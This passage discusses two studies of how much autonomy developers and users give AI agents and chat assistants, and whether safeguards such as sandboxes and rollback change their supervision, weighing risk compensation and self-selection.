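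Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable agents and 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, such as rollback, checkpoints or sandboxes. But when the researchers tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard, they found no significant association between how much autonomy developers gave the agent and their use of the safeguard. This doesn't rule out risk compensation, because cautious people may adopt safeguards and then loosen their supervision until it matches everyone else's. A survey at one point in time would then find no association.

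*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) gives some reason to expect strong self-selection. Participants could use a chat assistant to create, read, update or delete records, and the researchers expected them to use it less for more destructive operations. How much people used it looked more like a stable personal tendency than a response to the task. But the study measured only how often people used the assistant, and they may have handled risk by using it more carefully. It also varied the danger of the task but not the protection, so it doesn't show how the same people would behave once they had a sandbox.
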